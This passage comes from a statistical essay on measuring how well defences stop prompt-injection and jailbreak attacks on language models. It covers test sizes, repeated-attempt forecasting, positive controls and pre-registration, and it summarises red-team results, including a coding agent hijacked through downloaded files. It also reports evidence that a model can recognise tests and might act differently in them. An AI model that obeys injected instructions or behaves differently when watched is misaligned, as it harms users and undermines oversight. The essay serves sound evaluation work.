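n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 trials

Kaur calls this kind of false reassurance "false certification" and calculates how likely it is for tests of different sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed to bring it below 5% |
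|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | about 30,000 |

Public test suites are therefore large enough in most cases to rule out a 1% failure rate, but they are too small to rule out 0.1%. Ruling out a 0.1% rate still takes far fewer trials than detecting that a defence halves that rate, which takes 47,000 trials per condition.

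*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves that deciding during a test when to stop or what to test next does little to reduce the number of trials needed when the agent never fails during the test. It derives a minimum average number of responses that any valid test needs to certify such an agent, and shows that a plan with numbers fixed in advance comes close to that minimum.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

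The upper limit tells the tester which failure rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result. Kaur instead asks how far the result should change the tester's belief about which of two systems is being tested. The risky system fails at rate p and the safer one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is for each:

likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

The tester multiplies the odds that the system is the risky one by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way.

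With p = 0.1% and n = 520, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77. A tester who began with even odds would put the chance that the system is the risky one at 0.77/1.77, or 44%. If the test had found exactly one failure, the ratio would have been 2 × (0.999/0.9995)⁵¹⁹ = 1.54, because the risky system is twice as likely to fail on any given trial, and the chance would have been 61%.

The table converts Kaur's results for 520 trials into probabilities in the same way. Each row starts from 50%.

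| Failure rate of the risky system | Chance that the system is the risky one, after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

The rarer the failure, the less a clean result changes the tester's belief. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the failure rate p is below about 0.69/n, where n is the number of trials, and weaker evidence above that rate. For 520 trials, the threshold is about 0.13%.

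Kaur uses this to argue that ordinary benchmarks are not worthless, and the fall from 50% to 7% in the first row supports that argument. The comparison with a single failure is less impressive than it sounds. A risky system that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 trials on average, so a single failure is also evidence that the system is the safer one.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen change in the odds. To divide the odds by a factor F, the tester needs approximately

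n = 2 × ln F / p

For p = 0.1%, dividing the odds that the system is the risky one by 10 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each mistake would be. If deploying the risky system would be 100 times as bad as delaying the safer one, a tester who starts from even odds should deploy only once the odds have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes about 9,200 trials without a failure at p = 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

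The tester can also set the number of trials to the largest feasible and solve for p. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is at least 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000 trials. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks, but does not claim that any particular harm is that rare.

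This boundary depends partly on the judge. A stricter judge that also counts near misses records failures more often, so a test with no failures becomes more informative. For the office assistant, the tester could count every time the assistant asks to send a confidential file, even if the person refuses. This helps only if such requests reliably indicate that a real leak could happen.

### When an attack's failure is informative

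A benchmark sends fixed prompts, but Kaur's argument also applies to a skilled attacker. Let q₁ be the chance that the attacker breaks an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that the same attacker breaks a safe one. "Safe" means that the risk in real use is acceptable, so a determined expert may still break the system in a test. If the attacker fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

| Success on unsafe systems | Success on safe systems | Likelihood ratio after one failed attack | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
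|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

All three attackers look equally strong to a tester who knows only that they break unsafe systems 90% of the time. But a failure by the second attacker is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because this attacker fails 10% of the time on unsafe systems and 15% on safe ones. Even five failures in a row would leave a 12% chance that the system is unsafe, slightly higher than after one failure by the first attacker.

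One failed attempt by the first attacker provides about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts with no failures, if the risky system fails on 0.1% of prompts. Kaur chose these success rates to illustrate the argument and did not measure them, but they show why a more discriminating attack can be a better use of effort than a larger set of prompts.

### Positive controls

To estimate q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. For the office assistant, the developer could deliberately leave a gap in the filter and ask attackers to find it without telling them where it is. If they can't find it, their failure against the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure. The small model that captured no flags on eight undefended networks would have failed this check.

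The browser test had limited positive controls. Without safeguards, the same attacks broke 81 of the 129 environments on Opus 4.8 and, according to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, 98 on Sonnet 4.6. The attacks and the program that judged them therefore worked, but these controls cannot show whether the attacks would find a gap in the safeguards. A better control for that is Sonnet 4.6 with what appear to be the same safeguards, where attackers broke 7 environments.

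A control also needs enough trials. Suppose attackers break the assistant that has the deliberate gap in 9 of 10 campaigns. The Wilson interval for q₁ then runs from 60% to 98%. If q₀ is 10% and the real assistant starts with a 50% chance of being unsafe, a failed campaign against it would lower that chance to 10% when q₁ is 90%, but only to 31% when q₁ is 60%.

Estimating q₀ is harder, because the tester needs a system already known to be safe enough. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation. If attackers break safe systems no more than 30% of the time and unsafe ones 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio after a failed campaign is at most about 0.14. Kaur finds that developers often build vulnerable reference models, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed against these models.

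### Why a campaign counts as one trial

An expert sends 100 emails to the office assistant, rewriting each one after seeing how the last one failed, and all 100 fail. The emails form one campaign, and they may all fail for the same reason if the expert is pursuing a bad idea. Treating them as 100 independent trials would give an upper limit of 3% on the chance that an email succeeds. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. That limit is still 45% after five failed campaigns and 26% after ten.

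Campaigns count as separate trials only if each starts from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no information from earlier campaigns. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the argument by counting individual attempts as trials.

One clean campaign can be strong evidence that a system is safe. If an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. This conclusion requires knowing both rates, whereas the upper limit of 95% on the failure rate can be calculated without knowing anything about the attacker.

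### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume independent trials. If 100 clean trials are 25 variations of each of four emails, and variations of the same email always succeed or fail together, the upper limit is 53% instead of 3%. Treating these trials as independent therefore makes the system look safer than the test can show.

The attacks in the test must also resemble those the system will face. Finding no failures on one set of attacks puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless the tester has reason to connect the two. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks are therefore unlike ordinary use, but they could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks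 to compare them with.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often after Anthropic changed its tests. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that 2.68% of attack attempts in the coding test succeeded without the injection safeguards, compared with 0.56% in the earlier card. On the benchmark of attacks collected from competitions, the success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Anthropic added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Some of the increase may have come from Anthropic's classifiers, which now passed certain requests to the more vulnerable Opus 4.8.

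A different attack can also succeed where the browser attacks failed. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Rehberger had only asked the agent to summarise a web page. The attack relied on files that the agent downloaded, while the browser test put its attacks in screenshots and page text. Anthropic told Rehberger that the agent was working as designed, so the company might not have counted this as a failure in its own test.

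The 80% and 2.3% figures are compatible because they describe different attacks on different products. The browser test may overstate the risk from typical hostile pages, since professionals wrote the attacks and Anthropic chose environments where the model would always see them.

A third assumption is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. AISI examined this in a separate evaluation, reproduced in Anthropic's card, of whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs in one version of the evaluation and 2.8% in another. When asked to tell real deployment records from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI could not rule out that models recognise a test and act on it without mentioning it.

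These findings show that Opus 5 can often recognise a test, but not that it resists prompt injection better when it does. If it did, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use would be higher. Suppose a model recognises half of the 129 environments as tests and never fails in those. Only results from the other half are then evidence about real use, and the upper limit doubles to about 4.6%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit is about 23%. A positive control might not reveal this problem, because a weaker model may not recognise the same tests.

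The concern is smaller for a filter outside the model. If the office assistant's filter scores each email only by its text, an email will get the same score in a test as in real use.

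## Estimating failures over many attempts

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt, but a real attacker can usually try again. The developer of the office assistant also needs to know how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts. The formula used earlier, P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same success rate p.

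The formula's predictions can be badly wrong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% and 99%, respectively.

### Easy and hard cases

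The most likely reason for the gap is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose hostile emails succeed 10% of the time against the office assistant. If every email has the same 10% chance, 88% of them will succeed at least once in 20 attempts. But if half the emails have a 20% chance and the other half never work, the average is still 10%, and only 49% will succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Any difference between cases lowers the success rate over repeated attempts below the formula's prediction, as long as the attempts at each case are independent. CAISI's repeated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

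A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe these differences. It is a curve that shows how common each success rate between 0 and 1 is among the cases, and two parameters, a and b, set its shape. The average rate is a / (a + b), and the rates vary more between cases when a + b is small. The success rate within k attempts becomes

P(k) = 1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)]

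Two measured rates are enough to find a and b. For Opus 4.5, the rates at one and ten attempts give a ≈ 1.15 and b ≈ 23.4. The fitted distribution predicts 85% within 100 attempts, which is closer to the measured rate than 99% but still 22 percentage points too high.

A cruder estimate does better. It assumes that 39% of the cases can never succeed and that each attempt at the other 61% has a 7.7% chance of success. It also matches the first two points, and it predicts that 61% of all cases will succeed within 100 attempts.

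| Attempts | Measured | Same rate for every case | Beta distribution | 39% of cases never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 85% | 61% |
| 1,000 | not reported | nearly 100% | 99% | 61% |

The close match at 100 attempts does not establish that 39% of the cases are impossible, because each of them might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt. That chance would hardly show within 100 attempts but would matter within 10,000. The outcome after many attempts depends on the hardest cases, and the results at one and ten attempts contain very little information about them. The fitted beta distribution gives only about 7% of cases a success rate below 0.5%, but 37% survived all 100 attempts.

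The same problem is worse for Claude Opus 5, because its success rates are so low. Schneier quotes 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, for which the simple formula predicts 3.0%. Extrapolating to 100 attempts gives 18% with the simple formula, about 5% with a beta distribution, and about 3% if most cases can never succeed. Rounding adds uncertainty, because a published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. This alone moves the beta prediction between about 4% and 9%.

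These calculations also assume that an attacker learns nothing between attempts. VentureBeat describes Gray Swan's attack tool as learning from its failures, and says the Opus 4.5 figures come from coding environments. But Anthropic's system card for the model lists the Gray Swan benchmark under tool use, separately from its tests with adaptive attackers, so the figures may not come from an attacker that learns. Learning makes later attempts more likely to succeed, while hard cases make the success rate level off, and a measured curve combines the two effects. An attacker who learns can also succeed suddenly after hundreds of failures, as in the long campaigns against the chatbot with secrets in its system prompt.

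### How a defence's value changes with the number of attempts

VentureBeat reports computer-use figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in which safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a drop of 21.5 percentage points. At one attempt, the rate without safeguards was only 17.8%, so even a perfect defence could not have lowered it by more than 17.8 points.

We can learn little from the 200-attempt figures about how much the safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt. The figures match 11 broken scenarios out of 14 without the safeguards and 8 with them, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. If only one attempt in 200 broke each of the three extra scenarios, the safeguards might have stopped those three attempts and almost nothing else, in which case the reduction per attempt would be close to zero.

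The opposite is also possible. A beta distribution that fits the undefended rates at one and 200 attempts implies that many scenarios are easy to attack. If safeguards lowered every scenario's per-attempt success rate by the same proportion, they would have to cut it by about 90% to bring the 200-attempt rate down to 57.1%. Halving it would bring the 200-attempt rate down only to about 74%. A difference of three scenarios could also easily be chance. With the same scenarios in both conditions and no changes in the other direction, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25.

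The ranking of two defences can also reverse as attempts accumulate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests 100 times each to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. SAGE, a defence that has the target model check each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But over the 100 attempts at each request, SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and Llama Guard 3 on 10.

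If every request had been equally likely to get through, about 18 would have done so with SAGE and 99 with Llama Guard. Llama Guard's failures must therefore have been concentrated in a few requests that often got through, while SAGE's were rare but more widely spread. The counts of 12 and 10 are too close to rank the defences at 100 attempts, but a tester who looked only at single attempts would have concluded that SAGE was about 20 times as good.

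### When repeated attempts are the same attempt

Making 100 attempts is useful only if the attacker changes the attack between them, or if the target or the defence behaves randomly. Zhang and colleagues found that part of their own experiment met neither condition, because one attack always produced the same text for a given request and they had switched off the target's randomness. The target's 100 answers amounted to one attempt copied 100 times, although small differences caused by the server made some of them look different. The researchers turned the randomness back on and repeated the whole experiment.

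As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. After the correction, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main conditions. With 100 attempts, a ratio near 1/100 would be a warning, but not always a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high ratio does not prove that the attempts were independent, since two answers can differ in wording and still result from the same failed idea.

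### The beta-binomial estimator

When the tester has made n real attempts at each case, success within any smaller number of attempts needs no extrapolation. If s of the n attempts at a case succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For an email that worked in 3 of 100 attempts, this gives 27% within ten attempts. Averaging over the emails gives the overall rate.

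To forecast beyond n, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a beta distribution fitted to the results of every case. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each harmful request and record how many succeed.
2. Find the values of a and b that make these counts most likely. The calculation allows for chance, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a success rate above zero.
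3. Use the fitted value of a to extrapolate from the measured rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

P(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − P(n)] × (n / N)ᵃ

The term 1 − P(n) is the share of requests that remain unbroken after n attempts. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the exponent a is 0.4. The unbroken share is then 40%, and making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. The forecast is therefore that after 1,000 attempts about 16% of requests remain unbroken and 84% have succeeded.

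Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three jailbreaking attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate within 1,000 attempts, which takes 15,900 attempts per combination instead of 159,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's measured rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The simpler method does badly because it forecasts a success rate of zero for any request with no successes in the test.

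| Attack on GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges | Measured within 1,000 | SABER forecast | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a trained attack model | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random changes to letters | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |

These two attacks also show why ranking attacks by their success rate at one attempt can mislead. The random changes had a lower success rate than the trained model at one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

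Testers can use fewer attempts or fewer requests, but the estimates become less accurate. The average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points when the estimate used 50 attempts per request, and 1.3 points when it used 200. Using only 40 of the requests raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Feng and colleagues also reversed the calculation to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three examples, they forecast 466 attempts (484 measured), 382 (320 measured) and 197 (223 measured).

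The poor prediction from the two-point fit to the Opus 4.5 results is not evidence against SABER, which uses far more information. But the evidence for SABER comes from easy targets. Both models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, are old, and at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every combination. The same average error of 1.66 points would make predictions nearly useless for a system whose true rate is 2%. The fitted a and b also apply to only one set of requests, one attacker, one target and one judge, so changing any of these requires a new fit.

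### The dispute over the power law

SABER assumes a power law with exponent *a*, in which every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent grows with the number of attempts. If so, a forecast from early attempts will overestimate how many requests remain unbroken.

Biroli replaces the beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a request's success rate roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster. To compare the two distributions, Biroli ran 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on small Qwen models. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

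The table shows by what factor the forecast of the unbroken share typically missed when Biroli extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000.

| Target model | Biroli's distribution | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.9 |

On the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. SABER's good results at 1,000 attempts are therefore compatible with a slowly changing exponent. Its forecasts were also too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, which is the direction expected from Biroli's argument.

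Earlier work had reported that the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. After enough attempts, the single hardest request accounts for almost all of the remaining unbroken share, and repeated attempts at one request follow the simple formula. With more requests, the shift to exponential decline happened later. A sudden steepening of the curve may therefore reflect the test set rather than the model.

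Biroli used 30,000 answers per request, 300 for each of 100 varied prompts, to forecast the result of 10,000 attempts, so the forecasts did not reduce the number of runs needed. The study is useful for comparing the shapes of the two curves, but it does not show that a small test is enough. It also covers only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do to a commercial model. In a manual check, only 14% of the answers that the main judge flagged were harmful. When Biroli repeated the comparison with a stricter judge, the new distribution still gave better forecasts than the beta distribution.

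Neither distribution allows for requests that can never succeed. That may be reasonable for a model that draws its answers at random, but a message that a filter always blocks has a success rate of exactly zero. For a system with such a filter, both methods would forecast impossible successes once the number of attempts is large enough.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A developer with millions of users faces a different problem, because each user sends different text. Suppose one query in 10,000 always makes a model fail and all others are harmless. A test with 1,000 random queries has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one, but 100,000 real queries would include about ten. Repeating the same 1,000 queries would not help, because each would give the same result again.

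Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. They start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. This can be tiny but still measurable when every answer in the test looks safe. They convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

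Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that in many cases each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line.

Suppose the test has 1,000 queries. The most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 (10⁻³), and the most dangerous 0.1% have a probability of at least 0.01 (10⁻²). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. If the pattern continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 1.33 and then 0.89. The worst query would have a probability of about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

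In the main experiment, the researchers generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models that are now old, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, along with the versions of each before safety training.

| Forecast | Queries in the test | Queries in the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | A factor of 50 |
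| Chance of at least one bad answer, with one answer per query | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | A factor of 20 |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale, so a few very large misses affect them strongly. The worst-query forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Overestimating is normally safer than underestimating, but an overestimate by a factor of 50 could still lead a developer to delay a safe system.

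Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model's internal probabilities. Outside testers usually have to sample answers instead. The researchers tried sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. At 100 answers per query, a test with 1,000 queries requires 100,000 answers, so the method reduces the number of queries needed but not necessarily the number of times the model must be run.

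Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A test that looks only for a query that reliably breaks the model would miss this risk.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Both kinds of forecast extend a curve beyond the measured results. A tester can instead break a rare failure into a series of more likely steps, such as a hostile email first getting past a filter, and measure each one. If a failure requires five steps, and each happens 10% of the time after the previous one, the overall probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Estimating that probability directly to within about 10% takes about 10 million trials. Measuring the five steps separately, with 20,000 trials each, takes 100,000 in total.

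Most failures have no natural intermediate steps, so the tester needs a score for how close each trial came to failing. In subset simulation, a method from engineering, the tester runs a first batch of trials and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score kept becomes the cutoff. The tester then makes small changes to the kept trials to produce a new batch, restricted to trials that score at least as high as the cutoff. The tester repeats this until enough trials fail, then estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the shares that passed each cutoff by the share of the last batch that failed.

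The method depends on a good score. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) take this score from an AI model's internal representations, where failures and ordinary cases tend to lie in different regions. They first tested this on a program that recognises handwritten digits. Small changes to the images caused errors 0.40% of the time. SCARCE estimated this rate almost exactly, while an older staged method gave 0.96%. But direct sampling can estimate a rate of 0.40% to within 10% using about 25,000 trials, and SCARCE used more than 600,000 per image. The experiment therefore supports SCARCE's accuracy but not the hundredfold saving.

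The researchers then estimated how often jailbreaks would occur among a large group of users if, for instance, one user in 1,000 were an attacker. The target was Llama 3.1 8B. The score came from Llama Guard 3, which also judged whether an answer was harmful. A high score does not always mean a successful jailbreak, so SCARCE corrects the estimate:

jailbreak rate = share of messages with a high score × precision / recall

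Precision is the share of high-scoring messages that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that score highly. If 1% of messages score highly, precision is 80% and recall is 50%, the estimated jailbreak rate is 1.6%.

SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% of their value on average. The reference rates were uncertain by 27.9% in either direction, so the agreement cannot show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. The jailbreaks were also not rare in the data, where Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 5% to 25% among the attacks. They multiplied these by the assumed share of attackers to get the reference rates, which a tester could do without any staged method.

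The correction is the weakest part of SCARCE. When the researchers applied the precision and recall measured on one style of jailbreak to another, the estimates were about 60% of the correct rate. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attack brought the estimates within 3% to 4% of the correct rate at the same share of attackers, but this requires labelled examples of that attack succeeding. SCARCE's mathematical guarantee limits overestimates but not underestimates like these, and at 95% confidence it still allows an estimate 20 times too high.

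### More attempts, more users and new attacks

The Opus 4.5 figures show why a forecast for one determined attacker differs from a forecast for many attackers. When one attacker makes 100 attempts at the same case, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63.0%. If 100 attackers each make one attempt at a separate, randomly chosen case, the simple formula applies with the average rate of 4.7%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99%, and on average about five do. Differences between cases don't lower this result, because no one keeps trying a hard case.

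SABER and Biroli's method apply to a single attacker who keeps varying the attack in the same random way, but not to one who studies each failure and changes approach. Jones and colleagues' method applies to a growing number of users, provided that the new queries resemble those in the test. A developer can partly check this by sampling queries from a trial release, although people may use the finished product differently. SCARCE also needs an estimate of the share of users who are attackers, and an error in that estimate changes the estimated jailbreak rate by the same factor. If the true share is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the jailbreak rate will be ten times the estimate.

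None of these methods can predict how often a new kind of attack will succeed. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations with several turns. Repeating the baseline attacks would have measured their success rate more precisely, but would not have shown how often attacks succeeded in longer conversations. Likewise, even a perfect forecast for a million hostile emails would not apply to attack routes that the test left out, because the tester needs results from those attacks to extrapolate from.

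## Dividing a fixed budget of runs and reporting the result

Suppose the developer of the office assistant has a budget of 12,000 runs for deciding whether to keep the filter on incoming mail. Each run sends one email to one model, with or without the filter. The tester has to divide the runs among the 40%, 10% and 1% models before knowing their baseline rates.

### The pilot and the main tests

A pilot of 50 runs per condition on each of the three models takes 300 runs. On the 40% model, about 20 of the 50 undefended attacks succeed, which gives a Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. On the 1% model, the pilot has about a 60% chance of finding no successes, which would show only that the baseline is probably below 5.8%. Detecting a halving of the attack success rate would take about 1,550 runs in total at a baseline of 5.8%, but 94,000 at 0.1%.

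The tester therefore sends another 500 emails to the undefended 1% model. Five successes would put the baseline between 0.4% and 2.3%, a range that is still wide but excludes both extremes. The pilot can also expose crashed runs and judge errors while they are easy to fix. If the tester uses the pilot to choose the emails or the attacker, the main analysis should exclude the pilot's results.

The sample-size formula then gives the size of each main test, with an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

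| Use | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pilot on three models, with and without the filter | 300 |
| Extra baseline runs on the 1% model | 500 |
| Main test on the 40% model | 160 |
| Main test on the 10% model | 860 |
| Control runs, including legitimate tasks | 840 |
| Main test on the 1% model | 9,340 |
| Total | 12,000 |

Detecting an effect of half a percentage point on the 1% model takes 9,340 runs, which is 78% of the budget, and 4,670 different emails. Before committing to this test, testers should consider what else they could learn from those runs.

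### Three uses for 9,340 runs

| Use | Likely result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| More trials with the same emails | 47 successes in 4,670 without the filter, 23 with it | The filter stops 18% to 70% of the successful attacks of this kind |
| A stronger attack that succeeds 10% of the time | 200 successes in 2,000 without the filter, 100 with it | The filter stops 37% to 60% of this attacker's successful attacks |
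| A search for rare failures with all three layers on | No successes in 9,340 | At most 0.03% of emails like these succeed |

With more trials, the tester can show that the filter helps the model people will use, but only against emails that this model already resists 99% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on about 70 successful attacks.

A stronger attack gives a more precise answer with fewer runs. At a baseline of 10%, 4,000 runs are enough to detect a reduction as small as a quarter, which leaves 5,340 for developing the attack. That is enough for six searches of 800 queries each, the limit that Nasr and colleagues set per scenario. If the searches find no stronger attack, the baseline stays at 1%, and the remaining 4,000 runs can reliably detect only a reduction of about 70% or more.

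The search for rare failures has no undefended condition, so it cannot measure the filter's contribution. If the three layers are as effective on this model as in the earlier example, about 0.004% of emails succeed, and the search has a 70% chance of finding no failures. The tester could instead run 93 separate campaigns of 100 attempts. If none succeeded, the upper limit on a campaign's success rate would be 3.2%.

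The stronger attack is the best of these uses for a decision about the filter. The tests on the two weaker models already show whether the filter works at all, but the developer still needs to know whether it stops attacks that can beat the deployed model. The search for failures is more useful for deciding whether to release the assistant, especially with the strongest attack found so far.

### Rules set before the test

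A tester who has seen the results can nearly always find a comparison that favours the filter. To prevent this, the tester writes down the rules for comparison before seeing any results.

| Decision | Rule for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Smallest effect worth detecting | The filter stops a quarter of successful attacks |
| Main comparison | Success per attempt of the new attack on the 1% model, with and without the filter |
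| When to stop | After 2,000 emails per condition, whatever the results |
| Other comparisons | The 40% and 10% models, with Holm's correction |
| What would count against the filter | An interval that lies entirely below a reduction of a quarter |

Naming one main comparison helps keep the report honest and also preserves statistical power. If the developer instead required a significant result on all three models, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the chance that all three would detect it would be only 0.8³, or 51%.

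Kaur recommends pre-registration, publishing such rules before the developer decides whether to deploy the system. Developers had not adopted the practice in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports listed concrete results that would have disproved its conclusions about chemical and biological risks.

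### Holm's correction for several comparisons

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less and detects more real effects than dividing the 5% level equally among the comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts neither that comparison nor any later one as an effect.

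| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Counts as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the 40% model | 0.001 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Filter on the 10% model | 0.020 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Filter on the 1% model | 0.030 | 0.050 | Yes |

Dividing the significance level equally would set a threshold of 0.017 for all three results, and only the first would be significant. If the p-value for the 10% model were 0.028 instead, Holm's method would stop there, and the result on the 1% model would not count as significant either.

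The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas used Holm's method in this way for the exam ranking described earlier. The three gaps that failed all received the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because under this method an adjusted value can't be lower than that of a comparison with stronger evidence. An adjusted p-value is therefore better read as a pass or a fail than as a precise measure of evidence.

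### Stopping at the first favourable result

Suppose the filter does nothing, and the tester checks the results at regular intervals and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With one check, the chance of wrongly finding an effect is 5%. It rises to about 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. About half of these false findings would favour the filter. Even when a filter works, stopping this way tends to exaggerate its effect, because the test ends when the measured difference happens to be large.

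*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) classes this as p-hacking. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that confidence intervals for a fixed sample size lose their guarantee in the same way. Even Bayes factors are immune to the choice of stopping point only under particular conditions, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice.

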